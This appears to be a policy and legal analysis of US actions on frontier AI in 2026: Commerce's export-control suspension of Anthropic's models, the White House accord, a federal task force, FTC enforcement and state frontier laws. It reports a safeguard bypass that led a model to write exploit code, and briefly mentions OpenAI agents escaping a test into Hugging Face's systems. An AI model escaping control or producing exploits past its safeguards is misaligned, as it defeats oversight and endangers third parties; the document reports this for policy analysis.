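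When a customer uses Claude over the internet, the model stays on the provider's servers and only prompts and answers are transmitted. Commerce had consistently held that remote use of software is not an export unless the underlying technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover remote access.

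Export law also counts a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether an answer from Claude releases the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release. A Claude user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The letter had a stronger legal basis as applied to foreign engineers at Anthropic who handle the weights directly.

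One of the two main arguments for the government is that access to a model gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a competitor asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. However, the regulations do not treat sharing a compiled program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code.

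Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that a model's answer might itself count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. This theory seems stronger, but it covers only dangerous answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

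Legion LegalTech, a California customer that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the harm was "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left no restriction for a judge to block, so the suit probably did not settle whether remote access is an export. The controls had lasted 18 days, less than the 27 days Judge Lin needed to block the widest measures in the Pentagon dispute, which was quick for a court.

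### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration acted reluctantly.

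Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic made this comparison itself, but other developers could check it. If it holds, the output that Amazon reported was not especially dangerous. Officials could still have had reason to worry on 12 June, because one successful bypass may point to others. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Kessler told the House that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks,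 not on a phone call. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing body. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Publishing CAISI's evaluation would help to resolve the apparent conflict between these accounts.

Officials also gave reasons that called for different remedies. Sacks wanted the bypass fixed. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Others complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). All these concerns may have been sincere, but Anthropic had no way to tell which ones it had to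 satisfy, and it could do nothing about the security of government networks.

### Ninety minutes or several hours

Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports both accounts.

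These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The 90-minute deadline applied to an informal request, although *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) treats it as the deadline for complying with the letter. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls that day in which Amodei argued to senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic therefore had some chance to respond, but only by telephone, and by its own account it had received only verbal evidence. Even by the officials' account, less than a day passed between the first reported contact and an order affecting hundreds of millions of users.

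Anthropic may have used those hours badly. An article in Lawfare criticises the company for dismissing the warning. Taking Fable 5 down for a weekend while engineers examined Amazon's report would have been far less disruptive than losing it for nearly three weeks, though Amodei could not have known that when he refused.

### Whether Commerce singled out Anthropic

The suspicion that officials were targeting Anthropic came partly from the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel the company, while Sacks denied any connection. An administration official gave a neutral explanation, saying that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's capability level and that any future model crossing it would have to go through the government before release.

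If officials had written that rule down beforehand, it would largely answer the charge, because it would have applied to any competitor with an equally capable model. But nobody had published the threshold, and the official described it only after the letter went out. The stated reason for acting was also a bypass that revealed abilities Anthropic says many weaker models share. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if such abilities justify restrictions, Commerce should have sent letters to other developers too.

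OpenAI's experience in the same month gives some support to the official's explanation. The company showed the government its new model, GPT-5.6, before releasing it. At the government's request, it limited the first release, on 26 June, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5 the same day. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and wanted a "repeatable process" for later models. It released GPT-5.6 widely in July, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

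Officials also held back a competitor's model, which counts against the view that they cared only about punishing Anthropic. OpenAI accepted limits before its public release, whereas Anthropic's model was already in use. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Because officials did not need to issue an order, OpenAI had no decision to challenge and the public had no stated reasons to examine. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. This is close to jawboning, and Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) describes the result as essentially a licensing regime.

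### Presidential regulation

The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call government of this kind "presidential regulation". Their article *Presidential Regulation*, which Jotwell quotes in a review, defines it as the president's use of his own powers to regulate the economy in ways "not explicitly contemplated or directed by Congress". Those powers may come from the Constitution or from statutes that delegate directly to the president. They distinguish this from presidential administration, in which a president steers how agencies use the powers Congress gave them.

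They think presidents prefer to regulate this way because courts review presidential action less closely and because the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to consult the public before issuing rules, does not apply to presidents. They attribute the recent growth of this practice mainly to gridlock in Congress, broader theories of presidential power and judges' deference in foreign affairs. They object mainly that a president acting alone "decides which outside interest groups to consult" and which experts to hear. They do not accept that winning a national election makes such decisions democratic, because legislation requires compromise among representatives from across the country.

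The executive order of 2 June fits the definition well. Trump created a review scheme for an industry even though no statute called for one, and his administration settled its terms in private talks. The Commerce letter fits less well. Lutnick relied on powers that Congress and the export regulations give his department, so it was formally an agency decision, but White House officials were closely involved, which makes it look more like presidential administration.

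The letter's effects, however, match what Meyer and Sitaraman criticise. Officials heard from Amazon but not from Anthropic's other customers or allied governments, and they bypassed public comment and the usual interagency review. The theory's distinction between presidential and agency action therefore matters little to a developer. An agency letter can be as private and sudden as a presidential order when the statute is broad and the procedure is optional. Requiring the president to act through agencies would not make regulation much more predictable unless Congress also required those agencies to publish criteria and give reasons.

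### The case for speed and secrecy

If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks believed, hostile intelligence services could have used it within hours, and public rulemaking takes months. A public notice would have told attackers that a weakness existed before anyone had fixed it, and a detailed one might have helped them find it. An early warning would also have given anyone already misusing the model time to finish. Nolan cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though the evidence was unclear and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter. When officials cannot quickly tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one, stopping access first may be sensible, because they can restore access later but cannot undo an attack.

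Anthropic had also given officials reason to be cautious by keeping an earlier version of Mythos from wide release because of its hacking abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. The pressure led Anthropic to train a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags ordinary programming requests more often.

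This is a strong argument for letting officials halt access for a few days, but it does not justify everything they kept secret. Keeping the technique secret protects the public, but attackers would have learned little from the legal standard or the conditions for lifting the controls. The case for acting quickly also weakens with time. By the second week, other departments could have reviewed the decision and Anthropic could have answered the evidence in writing.

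Export control was a poor tool for the emergency as well. Lutnick's letter did not restrict American citizens inside the United States, so an American criminal there could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality and location. The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models for two weeks, though some of them might have helped with the repair.

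### Allies, customers and the demand for rules

The UK's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of frontier models, lost access to systems it was evaluating. A British member of parliament said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". A week before the letter, the administration had directed its national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system they rely on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the United States then imposed on its allies the kind of cutoff it would not accept from a vendor.

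Customers could lose a product they had built on in a single evening, through no fault of their own. Legion stressed in its complaint that a company cannot recover what it loses to competitors during a suspension. Customers elsewhere can reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier, preferably one outside American jurisdiction, but that shift would weaken the industry that the executive order was meant to promote.

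After the episode, developers asked for formal rules. Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law that applies equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI said that government reviews in their existing form were not sustainable, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the process "very productive". Kessler expected more rules on model releases but told the House that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

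Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A source told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. That seems plausible, since Amodei and the officials had no agreed definition of "minor" when they argued on 12 June about whether a bypass was minor. But if developers alone write the scale, they will also decide when the government may act against them, so an agency should at least set the score that triggers a suspension.

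## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's disputes, the developers that had asked for formal rules got a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

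### Four layers of controls

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord at length. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
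2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

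The accord is 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of the large developers. It does not name auditors, set deadlines or penalties, or define how dangerous a model must be before a company has to hold it back. The auditors report to the company's own board, and no government agency is responsible for checking whether a company keeps its word. The government makes no promises, so even a company that builds all four layers has no assurance that officials will not restrict its next model.

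An earlier set of promises was more exact about how long it would last and which models it covered. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that they intended to keep until regulations on the same issues came into force. Where those commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

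AI Central argues that every signatory already had all four layers, and that the accord commits them to less than several of them had publicly demanded that month. If Congress later turned the accord into law, smaller competitors would have to build from scratch what the signatories already have. This is a reasonable worry about regulatory capture, though it depends on such a law, which nobody has drafted yet.

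### A task force with a 120-day clock

On Sunday 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the risk memo against Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump did not say what powers the group would have.

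Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the Super Intelligence Force's charter. Members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and outside participants include David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. The charter treats industry as the main manager of AI risks. It directs the Force to review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and to recommend improvements that need no new legal powers. The White House can extend the Force's work or hand it to an agency.

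The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the members then commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss any new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord, and Michael took on the system through which developers will report breaches and bypasses. That same week the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they had not yet said how soon a company must report or what corrective action would be adequate (Stan, 2026).

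The Force had not published a report by early December. The most concrete related step so far is a Justice Department task force, made public on 5 November, which serves as the department's contact point for the Force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate AI investigations and write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures. That guidance could matter more to developers than the accord itself, since they may learn from it which controls prosecutors would accept as adequate.

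Michael's role is awkward because Anthropic would be reporting to an official with whom it is still in litigation. A reporting system works best when companies volunteer bad news early, and they are more likely to do so if the recipient cannot easily use the news against them.

### What can make a promise binding

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Breaking a public promise can still have consequences under ordinary law.

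The most direct way to enforce the accord is through Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC usually considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The signatories declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" and presented the four layers as a reason for customers and the public to trust their models. If a signatory advertised that commitment but never hired an outside auditor, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. It would struggle against a company whose controls were only weak, because the accord promises "robust" controls without defining the word.

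The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It usually negotiates a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. An AI developer's voluntary statement could become a legal duty in the same way.

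State attorneys general can bring similar cases without federal approval. On 14 October, eight of them each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

Liability law is another route. People harmed by a model could cite the accord as evidence of the precautions developers themselves consider reasonable, although a court would not have to accept it as the legal standard. Investors could sue if a company misled them about its audits. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to the board carry securities-law consequences serious enough to rival traditional oversight. They are partly right, because directors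 cannot easily plead ignorance once a board committee has a written warning from an auditor. But investors sue over their own losses, so securities law does little for a hospital or a city whose systems a model has broken into.

The accord is probably not a contract, since the government gives nothing in exchange. But a hospital or federal agency buying a model could use a contract to require the seller to maintain all four layers and let the buyer see the audit. If the seller failed to comply, the buyer could end the contract or claim damages. The contract could also define "robust", which the accord's signatories did not do.

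### The FTC chairman's two positions

FTC enforcement carries its own political risk, because the official who would decide whether a company broke its promise is also a vice chair of the president's task force. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public on 30 September, one day after the signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the day before the Force's first meeting. It is seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

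The timing was probably not as bad as it looks. Ferguson opened the investigation in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. Both companies have since admitted to serious incidents, which any consumer protection agency would have reason to examine. The investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for developers. The accord relies on outside evaluators, so both they and the companies will want to know what conduct could lead to a subpoena.

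At a Senate hearing in April, before he joined the Force, Ferguson said that White House officials had not asked him to take up or drop cases, although he had discussed policy questions facing the agency with the president's advisers (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). The president can dismiss FTC commissioners, so a chairman who resisted pressure would risk his job.

Policy has already changed the agency's enforcement once. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* describes this as the FTC's first action under a White House plan to revisit orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", and notes that the agency rarely reopens an order unless the company asks. But Ferguson had dissented from the original order as a commissioner, arguing that the law required proof of real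 injury, not just a tool that someone might misuse, so he may have been acting on his own long-held view. Either way, a settlement that a company expected to last for years could disappear when the commission's membership changed.

The meaning of "deceptive" can also be stretched. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's answers to pursue undisclosed objectives. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls this a fairly aggressive theory and traces the proposal to an executive order aimed mainly at state laws. An official who disliked a model's politics could describe its answers as distorted. Courts offer some protection. Techdirt, a blog fiercely critical of Ferguson, reports that a federal court held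 in May that an FTC investigation of a transgender health organisation violated the First Amendment. The FTC sued the organisation a month later.

### Michael's warning

On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, Michael gave a video interview to The Information, a technology news site. A White House official had already named export controls as a possible punishment for uncooperative companies. Michael endorsed the idea when his interviewers raised it, and added that the administration had other tools, such as Justice Department enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael cited the June letter to Anthropic as proof that the government would act. Michael said companies could count on this president "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

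The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents Michael's statement as a vow. His quoted words are somewhat milder, because they make export controls depend on a "real issue". He did not say what would count as a real issue or what cooperation requires, so developers have to guess at both.

### When pressure becomes unlawful

The leading case on jawboning is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she had urged insurers to cut ties with it, and had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not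 use threats of government action to punish or suppress its speech. To win, a plaintiff must show conduct that could reasonably be understood, in context, as such a threat. Courts consider the official's wording, tone and authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

Michael's statement fits most of that description. He named a penalty and gave an example of a company that had suffered it. His authority is less direct than Vullo's, because he works at the Pentagon and the Commerce Department issues export controls. But as vice chair of the president's task force, he can plausibly claim to speak for people who have that power. Developers also have reason to take him seriously because they watched Anthropic lose its two newest models in an evening.

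Michael's interview lacks a clear link to speech. Vullo pressed insurers about their business dealings, but the NRA argued that she did so because of what it advocated. Michael was talking about companies that refuse to withdraw a dangerous model. If "cooperate" means fixing a bypass or reporting a break-in, the interview alone would probably not meet the test. Using the same threat to stop a company from criticising the administration, or to change a model's political answers, would meet it. The Cato Institute fears the latter, and argues that the First Amendment protects much of the development and use of AI as expression. Courts have not settled how far that argument reaches. The interview could still become evidence in a later case, much as Hegseth's social-media posts helped Anthropic prove retaliation in California.

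The test therefore does not cover much of the pressure on developers. An official who privately threatens export controls unless a company delays a release may be regulating without any statute or procedure. Yet the company has a weak First Amendment claim, usually has no formal decision to appeal, and has a strong reason to give in instead of suing. An appeals court later held Vullo immune from damages, so even a successful suit may gain the company little.

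### Flexibility for whom

The administration argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Kupor told Axios that the worst mistake would be to build regulation on "a static set of knowledge" and live with the unintended consequences. Clayton adds that falling behind foreign rivals is itself a danger. Kupor still wants outside checks on companies, according to MeriTalk, with independent auditors reporting to company boards and officials keeping the ability to verify compliance and enforce existing law. By this reasoning, an accord is safer than a statute because companies can update it at their next meeting, while Congress may not revisit a statute for a decade.

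Cato's writers accept much of this. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step. But Cato objects that companies have taken on more and more duties while the government has accepted no limits on its own power. No published threshold defines when a company has broken the accord, and officials say they will not vet models before release but have kept the means to block one. Cato goes too far in saying that companies therefore cannot go to court, since Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures and won part of its case. But it is right that a judge has little basis for reviewing a decision without a written standard.

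Kupor's argument is strong against a law that fixes today's tests or computing thresholds, but much weaker against limits on officials. A requirement to give written reasons, or to hear a company within a week of restricting its model, would not go out of date as models improve. Clayton points to finance as an example to follow, where banks developed their risk models in cooperation with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Those agencies worked under statutes that set out what they could demand and let companies go to court. The Force could supply part of that without waiting for Congress, by publishing what companies must report to Michael, how quickly, and what kind of failure would lead Commerce to send another letter.

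## State frontier AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

Three states have written into law some of what the White House accord leaves undefined. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect in January 2027. Each requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes. The Trump administration opposes such laws, and Congress is considering preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws on the same matter.

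### Three laws from one template

New York's original bill differed from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators agreed to bring it into line with California's law, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July with a law also close to California's. The table's figures come from the final texts: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

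| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developers | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Same | Same |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted yearly audit by an outside firm |
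| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who enforces | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts; a new state office can fine developers that fail to register | Attorney general, through the courts; the emergency management agency can fine developers that fail to register |
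| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

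New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The fees should make the responsible offices less dependent on the budgets legislators set each year.

### Holding a company to its own framework

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions the company then takes, and the security of unreleased models. The company decides what to promise on each. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about following it.

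Suppose a developer promises that before releasing any new model, it will have outside experts test whether the model could help with biological weapons. The developer breaks the law if it skips the test, but a competitor that never made the promise can legally skip it.

This leaves an official little room to single out a company. An attorney general has to show a judge that the company departed from its own text, and cannot decide after an incident what a careful developer should have done. In California the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, too little to ruin it. None of the laws requires an official to approve a model or provides for recalling one, whereas Commerce Secretary Lutnick took two models offline with a letter.

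SB 53 also helps developers know in advance whether it covers them. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the Legislature on the law's definitions, and in doing so it must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check.

State officials still have some discretion. All three attorneys general are elected politicians who can choose which developer to sue first. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can write rules and add reporting requirements. This gives it more freedom than California's officials have, though a rule would normally bind every covered developer.

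### Following a weak framework faithfully

The same design lets a company comply with the law while following a weak framework, such as one that sets the danger threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, makes this objection in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The group points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

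The penalties may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break than a loose one. A developer can also loosen its framework and explain the change up to 30 days later. Publication at least lets customers and legislators see the change, and fear of embarrassment may deter a company from making the worst changes.

Illinois's yearly audit is meant to catch developers that break their promises. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective" judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection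 has some merit, since "substantially" has no fixed meaning. But the auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe enough, which would be far more subjective. California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 to reduce opposition, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

The incident rules are narrow too. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer would probably not have to report an escape like the one OpenAI's agents made into Hugging Face's systems, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

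Only SB 53 was in force in 2026, so only California's attorney general could have enforced any of these laws so far. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October relied on consumer protection law instead. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well developers are complying. California's Office of Emergency Services must start producing anonymised yearly summaries in January 2027, a year before New York and two years before Illinois.

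### Washington's pressure on the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to Mondaq, it directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so that companies do not face "50 discordant" ones. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws the department found too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funds from states with such laws.

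The FTC's proposed policy on distorted answers could also be used against states, because a state law requiring a company to alter a model's answers might conflict with it. That argument hardly applies to the frontier laws, which mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents.

In Utah, the White House intervened while a bill was still in the legislature. HB 286, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, used the same computing threshold as California. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use. Companies would have had 15 days to report incidents, and whistleblowers could have sued. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state senate's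 Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

The letter may not have been decisive, since bills fail for many reasons. It was also ordinary lobbying, which the White House is entitled to do. But when the White House calls a bill unfixable, the sponsor cannot save it by offering amendments. Fiefia's voters did not seem to mind his defiance. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

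The administration had less success in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state acted despite the administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. A Republican White House evidently has more influence over Republican legislators than over Democratic ones. November's elections gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, so that influence will extend to fewer states from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

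### One national rule or fifty legislatures

A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so it has to satisfy every state's rules at once. Supporters of preemption say one national law would be easier to learn and follow. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, promises developers "clear rules of the road", and his Democratic colleague Scott Peters contrasts uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". States accept the same reasoning for their own cities, since both SB 53 and the Illinois law stop cities from writing their own frontier rules.

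For now, the three states' laws differ little. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, publishes one detailed framework and hires one auditor will meet most of their requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and published a framework designed to fit all three, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The better argument for preemption is that state laws could diverge in the future. A fourth state could choose another threshold or ban something the others allow, and any legislature can amend its law every year.

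State laws have the advantage of being hard for one administration to remove. A new president rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but removing the three state laws would take an act of Congress, a court victory or the agreement of three legislatures. A company's compliance work is useful only if the rule survives, so durability matters more than whether a deadline is 15 days or 72 hours.

But state laws cannot protect a developer from federal officials. Anthropic could have complied fully with SB 53 in June and still received Lutnick's letter. Only Congress can limit what the Commerce Department or the Pentagon may do to a developer, so developers have good reason to want a federal law, whatever they think of state laws.

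A freeze on state laws without a federal standard would provide neither protection. Companies would have few specific duties until something went wrong, and officials would then improvise, as they did in June. The Senate rejected this option in 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

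### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Section 121 would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

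The draft combined a bar on state laws with federal duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a published safety framework, a form of outside audit and a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers. But the bar would last only three years, after which states could regulate development again unless Congress renewed it. A developer therefore could not count on a single national rule for longer than that.

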